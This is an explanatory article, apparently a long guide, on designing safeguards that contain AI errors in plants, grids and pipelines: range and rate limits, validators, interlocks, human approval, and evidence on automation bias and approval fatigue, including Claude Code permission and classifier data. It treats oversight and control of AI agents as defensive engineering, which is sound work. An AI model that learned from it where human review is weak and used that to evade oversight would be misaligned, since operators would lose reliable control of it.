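# Design safeguards that limit the consequences of AI errors in plants, grids and pipelines

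## What does it mean to limit the consequences of an AI error?

Operational technology (OT) is the programmable equipment that monitors or directly changes physical processes, such as those in chemical plants, power grids, pipelines and waterworks. Engineers distinguish it from information technology (IT), which handles a company's mail, accounts and orders. OT has used statistical models for many years. More recently, suppliers have begun to build AI into control devices, and researchers have begun to test language models on decisions that control-room operators now make. These systems sometimes give wrong outputs. Designers can try to make errors rarer, or they can arrange the plant so that an error does little damage. A safeguard is a design feature that limits the effects of a wrong AI output, whatever its cause.

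### From sensor to valve

The basic unit of OT is the control loop, usually described as in the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute. A sensor measures a physical property, such as flow, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a setpoint, or target value, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, pump or breaker, makes the correction. The sensor then measures the result and the cycle repeats, every few milliseconds in some loops and every few minutes in others. Operators watch the process on screens, where they can also change the setpoints. Loops can be nested, with one supplying another's setpoint. The fast conventional loops at the bottom move the actuators and hold the process at its setpoints. Engineers call these loops regulatory control.

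A chemical reactor might normally run at 2,700 kilopascals (kPa), roughly 27 times atmospheric pressure, and have an interlock that trips it at 3,000 kPa. An interlock is a mechanism that blocks or forces an action when a defined condition holds, and a trip is the automatic shutdown that follows. The 3,000 kPa limit comes from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant modelled on a real one, which control engineers have long used to compare their methods. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested language models on this process. An AI system might then propose the setpoint for the reactor's feed rate, which is how much raw material enters the reactor each hour.

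This AI system supplies a target flow, or setpoint, and conventional equipment moves the valve to reach it. Suppose the right feed rate is 100 units an hour and the AI proposes 130. The flow controller opens the valve until the meter reads 130, then holds the flow there. Regulatory control corrects departures from a setpoint, but it cannot detect that the setpoint itself is wrong.

When too much material comes in and no other control loop counteracts it, the pressure rises. It can rise 300 kPa above its normal level before the plant trips. If it rises by 10 kPa a minute, the operators have half an hour to notice, but at 100 kPa a minute they have only three minutes. The AI's mistake is the same in both cases, but the physics of the plant and the designers' safeguards differ.

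### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers commonly describe the layers between the valve and the head office with the Purdue Model, which sorts devices and networks into levels from 0 to 5. The levels and AI uses below follow *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners. The third column applies the same levels to the reactor.

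| Level | What sits there | In the reactor example | Typical or potential AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Pressure sensor, feed valve | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers close to the equipment | The controller that holds the feed rate | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
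| 2: local supervision | Supervisory systems and operator screens for one process | The screen on which an operator enters the feed rate | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems and data archives | The record of past pressures and feed rates | Predicting maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Orders and production plans | Language models and AI agents for workflows, analysis of plant data |

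Predictive models, which turn measurements into a forecast or a classification, are typically used at levels 0 to 3. Language models are used mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the company has exported from the plant. The agencies also list AI agents at these business levels. An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions through software tools, so it can take a wrong action as well as produce wrong text.

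Since the end of 2025, research has tested AI at lower levels of control. Alhazmi placed a language model directly above the regulatory loops, where it could change setpoints without a person approving each change. *OperAItor* (2026) proposes language-model agents for supervisory decisions in chemical plants and tests them on a purpose-built simulation of a reactor and distillation unit, with eight regulatory loops, 22 alarms and eleven simulated safety functions. Both projects ran in simulation, but they are aimed at systems like the feed-rate proposer in the reactor example, which sits at the supervisory levels, one step from the controller.

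### Rarer errors and smaller ones

If an AI system makes *f* dangerous proposals a year, and a fraction *p* of them gets past every safeguard, the plant can expect roughly *f* × *p* harmful events a year. Better training data and more testing lower *f*, while safeguards lower *p*. By this formula, cutting either one by the same factor has the same effect. Ten dangerous proposals a year with safeguards that miss one in a thousand lead to one harmful event a century on average, as does one proposal a year with safeguards that miss one in a hundred.

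Nobody knows *f*. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC) wrote in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. If the true figure in the example is 1,000 dangerous proposals a year instead of ten, the event expected once a century would happen once a year, and the plant's owner would have had no warning in the paperwork.

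The owner cannot simply test the model until its error rate is known. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study the British regulator commissioned from the safety consultancy, gives several reasons. Counting errors requires knowing the right answer for every input, and if engineers could write that down, they would probably have written ordinary software instead. The range of possible inputs is enormous, and a model's outputs can jump between neighbouring inputs, so good behaviour at 2,700 kPa and 2,720 kPa does not prove good behaviour at 2,710 kPa. Retraining a model to remove one error changes its behaviour elsewhere unpredictably, so test results apply only to the version tested. Performance also depends on the mix of situations the model meets, which shifts as sensors age and the plant changes.

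Even a spotless record proves less than it seems to. In Alhazmi's main trial the model kept the simulated plant within its hard limits in all 39 episodes. Treat those as 39 independent draws and the usual 95 percent confidence bound still allows a failure rate of about 7 percent. They were in fact 13 scenarios run three times each with different measurement noise, so the effective sample is smaller, and Alhazmi chose the scenarios to be informative, which leaves open how often a real plant would meet each one. To support a claim of less than one failure in a thousand, an operator would need some 3,000 representative trials without a single failure, and would have to start again after a model update. (This is no criticism of the experiment, whose purpose was to compare control methods.)

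The case for safeguards is that engineers can use established methods to specify and test how a capped setpoint or a pressure switch behaves. The three regulators likewise conclude that confidence may have to come from the architecture around the AI, since it cannot come from the AI component.

Some safeguards depend on the unknown *f* more than others. Adelard separates systems that tolerate any output from systems that detect a bad output or a bad state and step in. Suppose the plant's engineers can show that every feed rate from 90 to 110 units is safe in every condition the reactor can be in, and conventional software holds the AI to that range. Then the AI's error rate doesn't affect whether the reactor overpressurises. An interlock, by contrast, has to work each time the pressure reaches 3,000 kPa, and each time it has some chance of failing. An AI that sends the pressure there every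 week gives the interlock far more opportunities to fail than one that does so every ten years.

The nuclear regulators give an example in which an AI system affects a reactor it has no connection to. The system analyses maintenance records for a power station's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, and because each turbine trip can force a reactor trip, the reactor's protection system has to act more often than it should.

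Limiting the consequences of errors does not settle whether an AI is worth using. Adelard points out that a random number generator confined to a safe range would be just as safe as an AI confined to it. Someone still has to show that the AI does the job better than a conventional controller, which depends partly on its error rate. Tight bounds also reduce the benefit, because an AI that may only choose between 99 and 101 units has very little to optimise. Sometimes a known hazard outweighs an unmeasured error rate. The regulators give the example of robots that handle radioactive material inside a sealed glove box, where the risk that the AI damages the containment may be negligible compared with the radiation dose that workers avoid.

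### What each safeguard limits

Some safeguards restrict who acts. In an advisory role, the AI only informs or recommends, and a person carries out every action. For example, the operator reads "130" on a screen and decides whether to type it in. With human approval, the system carries out the command itself, but only after a person confirms it. Both safeguards stop only the errors that the person recognises, so errors that look reasonable get through. In closed-loop control, the AI's outputs reach the process without a person approving each one.

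A fallback mode returns control to the conventional system or to the operators when the AI's output goes missing or fails a check. For instance, the reactor might go back to its last accepted feed rate. This only helps if something detects that the AI has gone wrong, and if the operators still know how to run the plant without it.

Other safeguards restrict how far and how fast a value can move. A range limit might keep the feed rate between 90 and 110 units, and a rate limit might allow a change of no more than two units in ten minutes, so that a mistake takes effect slowly enough for people to notice. A validator is conventional software that checks each command the AI proposes before accepting or rejecting it. It can apply the fixed limits and also test the command in a simulation of the plant. It would reject a proposal of 1,300 units caused by a misplaced decimal point, but it may well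 accept 108 units, which is within the range, on a day when the cooling is too weak for that rate.

Interlocks restrict which states the process may enter. They respond to the pressure itself, regardless of what the AI proposed or why. In hazardous plants, the last interlocks to act usually form a safety instrumented system (SIS), which has its own sensors, logic and actuators, separate from normal control. The SIS brings the process to a safe state, in which the hazard in question cannot occur. On the day of weak cooling, it acts if the 108 units drive the pressure to 3,000 kPa. This protects the reactor and its surroundings but causes a shutdown.

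Network separation restricts which systems the AI can reach. If an agent on the business network receives a copy of the plant's data but has no route back to the controller, it cannot change the feed rate, even if it errs badly or someone takes it over. Designers can similarly limit an AI within a single program by leaving out dangerous commands. In Alhazmi's system, the model could choose from a short list of actions, such as a bounded setpoint change or an orderly shutdown, and the interface had no instruction for moving an actuator directly. An agent with no route to the plant can still do harm if people act on its bad advice.

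Engineers combine these measures because each has gaps, and the three nuclear regulators insist on several independent layers so that safety never depends on a single one. Making the layers independent is difficult. If the AI, the validator and the interlock all read one pressure sensor, and that sensor sticks at 2,700 kPa, all three will use the same wrong reading.

### The December 2025 guidance

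The Purdue table comes from guidance that nine agencies from seven countries published on 3 December 2025. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity authorities of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP and several security companies also contributed. The guidance is voluntary and overrides no existing law, so its influence comes from the standing of the agencies behind it.

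The guidance has four principles. The first three say that owners and operators should understand AI and its particular risks, ask whether a given use in operational technology (OT) is justified when an established technology might be enough, and set up governance and testing. The fourth, called "safety and security practices" in the introduction and "oversight and failsafe practices" in the body, contains most of the material relevant to limiting consequences. In its announcement, the NSA (2025) listed fail-safe mechanisms "to limit the consequences of failures" among the key measures.

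The agencies' strongest statement is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Their reasons are that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can fabricate plausible but false information. They do not define a safety decision, and the reactor example shows why a definition would help. Whether to trip at 3,000 kPa is a safety decision. Choosing the feed rate is usually a production decision, but at 2,950 kPa it determines whether the plant trips. Alhazmi's model made choices of this kind in a layer below the safety instrumented system, which stayed in place. Alhazmi argues that the results contradict the view that language models are too unpredictable to rely on above a safety-critical loop.

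The agencies are more permissive about control in general. They advise operators to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, citing safety and latency (the delay before an AI system responds), but they don't rule it out. They urge caution where AI directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before anyone monitoring the screens notices it. They suggest using thresholds or independent sensor readings to determine when a person must step in.

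They also say that any process that relies on AI should have a fallback mechanism that returns it to traditional automation or manual operation. Operators should set thresholds for the switch in advance, such as a minimum level of AI performance. The agencies leave the choice of thresholds to each operator, which is probably unavoidable in a document meant for both dams and chemical works, but it leaves the difficult engineering undone. Both of the document's worked examples are about predicting maintenance, where a wrong output wastes a spare part or misses a failing machine, and neither covers an AI that changes a setpoint.

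On 30 April 2026, the NSA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, a document specifically about AI agents. ASD's ACSC, the Australian centre, and five of its partners recommend in it using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never granting them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. The advice was written for IT environments, so plant engineers have to work out how it applies to valves and setpoints. Read literally, it rules out an agent that sets the reactor's feed rate. The December guidance does not rule one out, though it prefers that a person decide whether to act on the agent's proposals.

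## How much protection does a person between the AI and the equipment give?

Designers can keep a person between the AI and the equipment by limiting the AI to giving advice, requiring a person to approve its changes, or giving the operator a veto. Under a veto, the AI announces a change and makes it unless the operator objects in time. How much each arrangement protects depends on the kind of error, how much time the operator has, and whether the operator has a source of information about the plant other than the AI.

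### Advice, approval and veto

*Agentic Industrial AI* (2026), a brochure from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes GridCompanion, an advisory agent for control rooms of electricity distribution grids. After a fault, a language model selects which conventional tools to run, such as a power-flow calculation, and turns their results into a prioritised set of options. The operator can inspect every step, including the parameters passed to each tool. GridCompanion does not operate switches or change setpoints.

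An AI that only gives advice can easily be given control as well. The same brochure covers an assistant with read-only access to an injection-moulding machine and a related version that can carry out simple control tasks on a test plant with tanks, a pump and a valve. The two differ mainly in what the plant's owner permits. Google also moved its data-centre cooling AI from advice to direct control.

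In a system that Graul, Żarski and Mikołajewski published in *Applied Sciences* in 2026, a language-model agent proposes maintenance and scheduling actions, and a cryptographic gate blocks any physical machine action until a person authorises it. In an earlier study, *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002) gave people running a simulated spacecraft atmosphere an expert system that diagnosed faults and carried out the recovery, subject to the person's approval or veto.

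Approval and veto differ most when nobody answers. Suppose the AI wrongly proposes raising the reactor's feed rate from 100 to 130 units while the operator is on the telephone. Under approval the feed stays at 100, but under a veto it goes to 130. Now suppose the cooling weakens and the AI rightly proposes cutting the feed to 80. Under approval the feed again stays at 100, and the pressure climbs while the request goes unanswered. A designer could therefore require approval for increases and let decreases go ahead unless vetoed, provided that less feed is safer.

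The table follows three errors through the three arrangements.

| Error | The AI only advises | The AI acts after approval | The AI acts unless a person objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendation: a feed rate of 130 | No effect until the operator types it in | No effect until the operator confirms it | Takes effect if the operator misses the deadline |
| Missing warning: the AI overlooks a rising pressure | No advice appears, and the operator must notice unaided | No request appears, so there is nothing to refuse | No announcement appears, so there is nothing to stop |
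| False information: the AI reports 2,700 kPa when the pressure is 2,900 | The operator acts, or sits still, on a false figure | The operator approves a command that fits the false figure | The operator sees no reason to object |

The arrangements differ only in the first row. A person who controls the AI's commands cannot catch a missing warning, because there is no command to stop. To catch that error or false information, the operator has to monitor the plant through a source other than the AI. Being able to inspect the AI's reasoning gives only limited protection. GridCompanion takes its measurements from the control system that the grid's operators already use, so a bad measurement there can mislead both the AI and the operators. It also chooses which analyses to run. If it omits the one that would have revealed an overloaded line, the operator can inspect every step it took and still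 not learn of the overload.

### The time budget

When the reactor's pressure rises by 10 kPa a minute, the operator does not get the whole half-hour before the trip at 3,000 kPa. An alarm has to sound first, and a correction takes time to work. The operator's share is:

(trip pressure − alarm pressure) ÷ rate of rise − delay before the correction takes hold

Suppose the alarm sounds at 2,800 kPa and a cut in feed takes five minutes to stop the rise. Ten of the 30 minutes pass before the alarm, and the feed cut needs the last five, so the operator has 15. The operator might take two minutes to notice the alarm among others, eight to work out whether the cause is the feed, the cooling or a faulty sensor, three to decide and two to act, which uses all 15. If the pressure rises at 20 kPa a minute, the operator has only five minutes to do the same work. At 40 kPa a minute or faster, the operator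 has no time to act, and only the interlock protects the reactor.

Real analyses can use much longer times than this. Process Improvement Institute (2026), a safety consultancy, works through a case in which operators have more than 60 minutes to switch between storage spheres before one runs low. It still lists their response only as a possible safeguard, provided they act quickly enough.

An AI can give an operator more time to respond by warning early. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant, where a panel displayed the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm went off. If such a panel gave its warning at 2,710 kPa instead of 2,800, the reactor's operator would gain nine minutes, but only when the AI made a prediction and it was correct.

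When an operator approves a proposal, the mistake has not yet reached the plant, so the pressure is still 2,700 kPa and the instruments look normal. The operator has to judge the figure of 130 units from knowledge of the reactor, which can take minutes, but can click to approve it in seconds. In the two laboratory runs by Graul and colleagues, the maintenance case took 14.9 seconds, including 1.7 seconds of computer time, and the scheduling case took 62 seconds, including about 15. Most of the remainder was the person's approval. Each figure comes from one response in one scripted run, so they show only that approval can be quick. Whether 13 seconds is long enough to check a maintenance action depends on the action.

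### The credit that safety engineers give a person

In layer of protection analysis, engineers list the events that could start an accident and estimate how often each occurs. They give each independent safeguard a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when needed, and multiply each event's frequency by the PFDs of the safeguards against it. An operator who responds to an alarm can count as one of these safeguards. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives 0.1 as the typical PFD for operator action and 0.01 as the best. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, a paper on a tool for these assessments, treats a PFD of 0.1 as one "credit". The tool can indicate that more credit may be possible, but its scope does not include working out a second one.

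A PFD of 0.1 can be reasonable even for a trained operator who only has to close a valve, because the number has to cover the sensor, the alarm and the valve as well as the person. Suppose the person fails once in 100 alarms and the alarm itself fails once in ten. The layer then fails about 11 times in 100, and it would still fail 10 times in 100 if the person never made a mistake. HSE likewise says that the alarm system must be reliable enough to support the better figure of 0.01.

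The protection a person gives also depends on the circumstances. In a chemical plant the action is usually simple, as Process Improvement Institute (2011) observed, but other tasks are almost always under way when the alarm sounds, and nobody can predict what state the rest of the process will be in. Before crediting the response as protection, the consultancy considers whether there is time for it, whether the person is physically able to do it, what other tasks compete with it, how many people must coordinate, and what judgement or calculation it requires.

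The layer must also be independent, which is hard to achieve in a control room. HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) lists three ways it can fail to be. The operator may use a valve that belongs to another safeguard, may rely on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm, or may have other demands on their time. At the storage spheres, operators normally decide when to switch by reading a level indicator. Process Improvement Institute gives no credit to the low-level alarm on that indicator, because the indicator fault that misleads the operators also disables the alarm. A separate level transmitter in the safety instrumented system can receive credit. The consultancy also wants the response written in a troubleshooting guide, so that operators do not have to work it out during the event.

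An operator who sees the reactor only through an AI's summary is not an independent check on the AI. Suppose the AI misreads the cooling system, proposes 130 units, and writes the paragraph explaining why 130 is safe. The same fault has then produced both the proposal and the evidence for it, so the operator's chance of catching the mistake is far below the nine in ten implied by a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1. A separate pressure gauge and alarm would at least alert the operator to the mistake once the pressure rose.

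Approving a proposal also differs from answering an alarm. An alarm alerts the operator to a known problem, and the plant has usually prepared a response. An approval request usually arrives when nothing appears wrong, and the operator has to judge the proposal. An engineer who assigns a failure probability of 0.1 to "operator reviews AI proposal" is using a figure meant for alarm response.

### What people do with wrong advice

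The experiments nearest to the reactor example used a simulated life-support system, in which tanks, valves and sensors keep the air in a space capsule within limits. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to run the system and identify nine kinds of fault. Fourteen students worked without help, and three other groups of 14 had an automated aid. The aid named the fault for the first group, also listed the actions to take for the second, and carried out the actions for the third once the student approved. The experimenters told all three groups that the aid was imperfect and that they must check its diagnoses. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly and the next one incorrectly.

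Thirteen of the 14 unaided students identified that fault. With the aid, 43 percent of those who received only a diagnosis followed the wrong one, as did 50 percent of those who also received recommended actions and 36 percent of those who approved automatic action. The differences between the groups are too small to mean anything with 14 people in each. Pooled, 18 of 42 students went along with the error, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 29 to 58 percent. As a safeguard against the aid's first mistake, the students had a PFD of about 0.4, and it made no measurable difference whether they typed in the actions themselves or approved them. (An earlier experiment with pilots, which Manzey and colleagues review, did find a difference. Wrong information about ice on the aircraft did more harm when the aid also recommended what to do.)

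Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid against the available evidence. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to refute it, so laziness explains less than half of these cases. Those 11 spent no longer on each reading than usual, while the students who caught the error slowed down when the numbers did not fit. In a second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked the students what they had seen. Five had checked everything and still followed the bad advice, and four of those five could not report the readings correctly. Three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much too low. A log of which screens an operator opened before approving a command would not have revealed this problem, because all five had opened every screen they needed.

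The aid was still worth having. Aided students diagnosed ordinary faults correctly almost every time, while the unaided group was right about 91 percent of the time. If students misdiagnose 8 percent of all faults without the aid and 43 percent when the aid is wrong, then by rough arithmetic the aid reduces total wrong diagnoses as long as it errs less than about one time in five. A plant could therefore have fewer accidents with an AI adviser and a person than with the person alone, even if the person is a poor safeguard against the adviser's errors.

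Missing warnings may be worse. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 engineering students ran a version of the same simulation for 100 minutes, with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The aid gave no alarm for the tenth fault. Among students who had only been told that such failures were possible, 80 percent did not notice the fault before the system reached an extremely critical state. At the end of the session, the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74 percent of all the students followed it.

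None of these experiments gave professional plant operators wrong advice from a modern AI, and there are reasons to think professionals would do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. Where experts did work that matched their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9 percent of trials on an identification task, and West Point cadets did so in 3.9 percent. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake and rejected correct advice.

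Participants in that experiment gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, so following bad advice meant abandoning a judgement they had already made. A control room operator who receives a finished proposal has made no such judgement, and this difference probably matters. Rejecting good advice can also do harm in the reactor. If the AI correctly recommends less feed and the operator refuses, the pressure keeps rising.

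### Approval fatigue

The largest body of data on people approving an AI agent's actions comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described the resulting "approval fatigue", and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97 percent of permission requests. That figure alone proves little, since most requests are harmless and deserve approval.

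In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a plainly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) was therefore 0.86 for the person and 0.11 for the classifier.

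Anthropic sells the product whose new default these figures support, and the test conditions favored the software. The testers were not working on their own code, and nobody's safety depended on them. Reactor operators know what an overpressure can do, and they are responsible for the plant. Coding agents may also ask for permission hundreds of times a day, which a well-designed control room would not allow. The 13.6 percent is therefore a poor estimate for operators. However, the test made the error easy to see. A request to wipe a disk looks dangerous, whereas a feed rate of 108 units on a day of weak cooling looks like any other feed rate.

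The decline over the session is more likely to carry over, because it depends on repetition rather than anything specific to programming. If a reactor AI proposes a new feed rate every ten minutes, it makes about 52,600 proposals a year. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, the operator sees about five dangerous proposals a year among more than 52,000 harmless ones. The operator would probably pay less attention to the fifty-thousandth proposal than to the first. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the closest equivalent in its business to a plant.

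### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about process control and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they regard people as unreliable. Yet they leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, in particular taking over when the automation fails.

Operators need skill to take over from automation, but automation removes the practice that maintains that skill. An operator who has mostly watched a process tends to overcorrect and then wait to see what happens, while one who has controlled it by hand makes small, well-timed corrections. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Yet operators take over when something unusual is wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. Bainbridge pointed out that the automated plants of her day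 relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that process operators often came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. The reactor's whole margin is 30 minutes, so an operator who has not been following the process could spend all of it catching up. Having operators monitor the process continuously does not solve the problem, since laboratory studies found that even motivated people cannot attend for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

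Her last difficulty is that a person asked to approve a computer's decision cannot check it by repeating the work if the computer makes that decision because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. In the reactor, the operator would reject a feed rate of 1,300 but accept 108.

In recent work on alarms, *Managing the unexpected* (2025) likewise describes disengaged operators who suddenly become essential when the automation fails and an alarm sounds. Reliable automation can make this disengagement worse. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013) attributes occasional over-reliance to the long period in which highly reliable automation works properly before it first fails. This complicates the formula *f* × *p* for harmful events, because when the safeguard is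 a person, making the AI's errors rarer (a lower *f*) may increase the share that gets past (a higher *p*).

The experiments support Bainbridge only in part. When Manzey and colleagues took the aid away at the end of the first experiment, the students whose aid had carried out the repairs had become slightly worse at stabilising the system by hand, while the other aided students had improved with practice. No group had become worse at diagnosing faults. Lorenz and colleagues had the aid fail completely in a tenth of their trials. Contrary to what Bainbridge's argument would predict, operators who had been receiving only advice slowed down more than those whose aid had also been carrying out the recovery. The second group had used the time saved on manual steps to study the fault. Both experiments lasted only hours or days, whereas skills erode over months and years, and Manzey and colleagues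 caution that their result may underestimate the loss of skill in real plants.

### Do the remedies work?

Independent instruments can reveal errors that no approval step can catch. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training plant staff to check AI outputs against alternative sources, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. In the reactor, this might be a second pressure transmitter, wired separately, with a display that the AI cannot write to. But 11 of the Berlin students did not take in the contradicting readings in front of them. A second gauge is therefore more useful with its own alarm, which sounds at 2,800 kPa whether or not anyone is looking.

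Asking for approval less often and asking about larger decisions should both counter fatigue. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval, against 3 percent of individual permission requests, though many of the plan rejections were presumably about taste rather than danger. The reactor's designers might let changes of up to five units through without approval and send only larger ones to the operator. If that reduced 52,600 requests a year to 730, and all five dangerous proposals were among them, one in every 146 requests would be dangerous instead of one in 10,000. However, a small change that was dangerous would reach the plant without review.

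The design of the approval request also affects how well people catch errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Many approval screens require one click to accept but a completed form to refuse. People can also check less when a quick approval saves time. In the Berlin simulation, approving quickly started the repair sooner, and students with that version spent less time checking than those who received only a diagnosis. In the earlier veto experiment, the waiting time was fixed, so answering quickly gained nothing, and people checked more, although differences in time pressure and practice make the comparison uncertain. A control room could impose a minimum delay before approval of any change that is not urgent. It could also ask the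 operator for an expected feed rate before showing the AI's figure. The identification experiment used this order but did not compare it with showing the advice first.

Practice that includes failures has the best experimental support. Half of the students in the 2008 experiment met two missed alarms during training. When the aid later missed a fault, 18 percent of them overlooked it too, against 80 percent of those who had only heard that this could happen. But both groups followed false diagnoses equally often, so people evidently learn to distrust the particular function that failed. In the second experiment by Manzey's group, with 88 students, 9 of the 44 who had never seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis followed one, against 2 of the 44 who had. Those who had seen one regained their trust slowly, over about 20 correct diagnoses, but kept checking thoroughly. Operators therefore need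 to experience each kind of failure, which they can do in a simulator in an afternoon. These students were tested within the same session, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts.

Warning people about automation bias has worked less reliably. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* reports a flight-simulator study in which participants who had learned about the bias and been encouraged to verify the system outperformed a control group. But up to half of the Berlin students followed the wrong diagnosis despite a warning. In the flight simulator, two-person crews were as susceptible as people working alone.

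Exposure to AI failures does not maintain operators' skill at running the plant by hand. To maintain that skill, Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or giving them regular simulator practice, though she noted that nobody can simulate faults nobody has thought of. Manual control reduces the efficiency that the owner bought the AI to provide. She concluded that the most successful automation, which needs intervention least often, may require the greatest investment in training.

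People remove safeguards that interrupt them, and technical enforcement prevents this. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking them, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Graul and colleagues built a gate for factories that stops the machine from moving without a documented authorisation. They motivated it partly with a survey of 117 people in industry, 47 percent of whom said that human oversight is irreplaceable, but the survey did not measure how many errors people catch. The gate proves that someone gave approval, but not that they understood what they were approving. It also has to bind the approval to the exact command, or an operator could sign a summary that reads "103 units" while the agent sends 130.

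An enforced gate lets the plant's owner measure how reliably the operator catches dangerous proposals. From time to time, the owner could insert a dangerous proposal that is disconnected from the equipment, as the research vendor did with the testers, and record whether the operator refuses it. About 30 refusals in a row would support a PFD of 0.1 at 95 percent confidence for errors like the ones inserted. The tests would also give operators regular experience with wrong proposals.

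## How do range limits, rate limits and software checks contain a wrong command?

A few lines of conventional software will reject a feed rate of 130 units every time, while a tired operator may approve it. How well this protects the reactor depends on what the software's designer knew about the plant. For a fixed limit, the designer only needs to know one safe range. More elaborate checks account for the plant's current condition and leave the AI more freedom, but they need working sensors and an accurate model of the process.

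### Limits on size, speed and number

A clamp replaces any value outside a range with the nearest value inside it. If a reactor's feed rate must stay between 95 and 105 units, the clamp sets it to min(105, max(95, proposal)), so a proposal of 130 becomes 105. A validator can instead reject the proposal and keep the last accepted value. Suppose the last accepted rate was 100 and a misplaced decimal point produces a proposal of 1,300. The clamp raises the feed to 105, the highest rate it permits, while rejection leaves it at 100. Clamping therefore suits values slightly over the limit, but values that make no sense are better rejected.

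Suppose each 1 percent of extra feed eventually adds 20 kPa to the reactor's pressure. Under a range limit of 5 percent, the AI can add at most 100 kPa, however bad or frequent its proposals are. That would raise the pressure from 2,700 to 2,800 kPa, which is still 200 kPa below the trip point. The widest range that avoids a trip is the original 300 kPa margin divided by 20 kPa per percent, or 15 percent.

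On a day when cooling is weak, each percent might add 40 kPa. The 5 percent limit still works because it allows a rise of only 200 kPa, but a 10 percent limit would allow a rise of 400 kPa, which would cause a trip. The designer therefore has to base the range on the worst cooling the plant could have, so the plant gives up some production on every normal day.

A rate limit is useful when the owner wants a wider range. Say the reactor may occasionally run at 130 units, and the AI wrongly proposes 130 on an ordinary day. If the feed may rise by only 1 percent every 10 minutes, the 15 percent rise that causes a trip takes 150 minutes. The pressure climbs by about 2 kPa a minute, and the alarm at 2,800 kPa sounds after 50 minutes. If a cut in feed takes five minutes to work, the operator has 95 minutes to respond. The rate limit only delays the trip, so an operator or an automatic system still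 has to cut the feed in time.

The same limit can also delay a good correction. At 1 percent every 10 minutes, cutting the feed from 110 to 80 units takes five hours. Where less feed is always safer, the designer can limit increases strictly and allow fast decreases. For some equipment, neither increases nor decreases are always safe. For example, too little flow through a furnace tube can overheat it.

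A required wait between changes gives the plant time to respond. If the pressure starts to move only five minutes after a change in feed, an AI that adds one unit of feed every minute until the pressure moves will add about five units too many. A cap on the total change per hour stops the AI from reaching a dangerous value through many small steps, and a cap on the number of changes also reduces wear on the valve.

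Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, used nearly all of these devices on a real test plant in South Korea that dries air for industrial rooms. Language-model agents could change the plant's setpoints only through a single piece of code, which checked whether the setpoint was on the list allowed for that run, whether the value was in range, and whether a person had recently changed something. The code then applied limits on step size, hourly change and cumulative change, and a waiting time. It wrote the value, read it back to confirm it, and logged the command. Within these limits, the agents still brought the controlled variable into its target band in 12 of 14 live runs.

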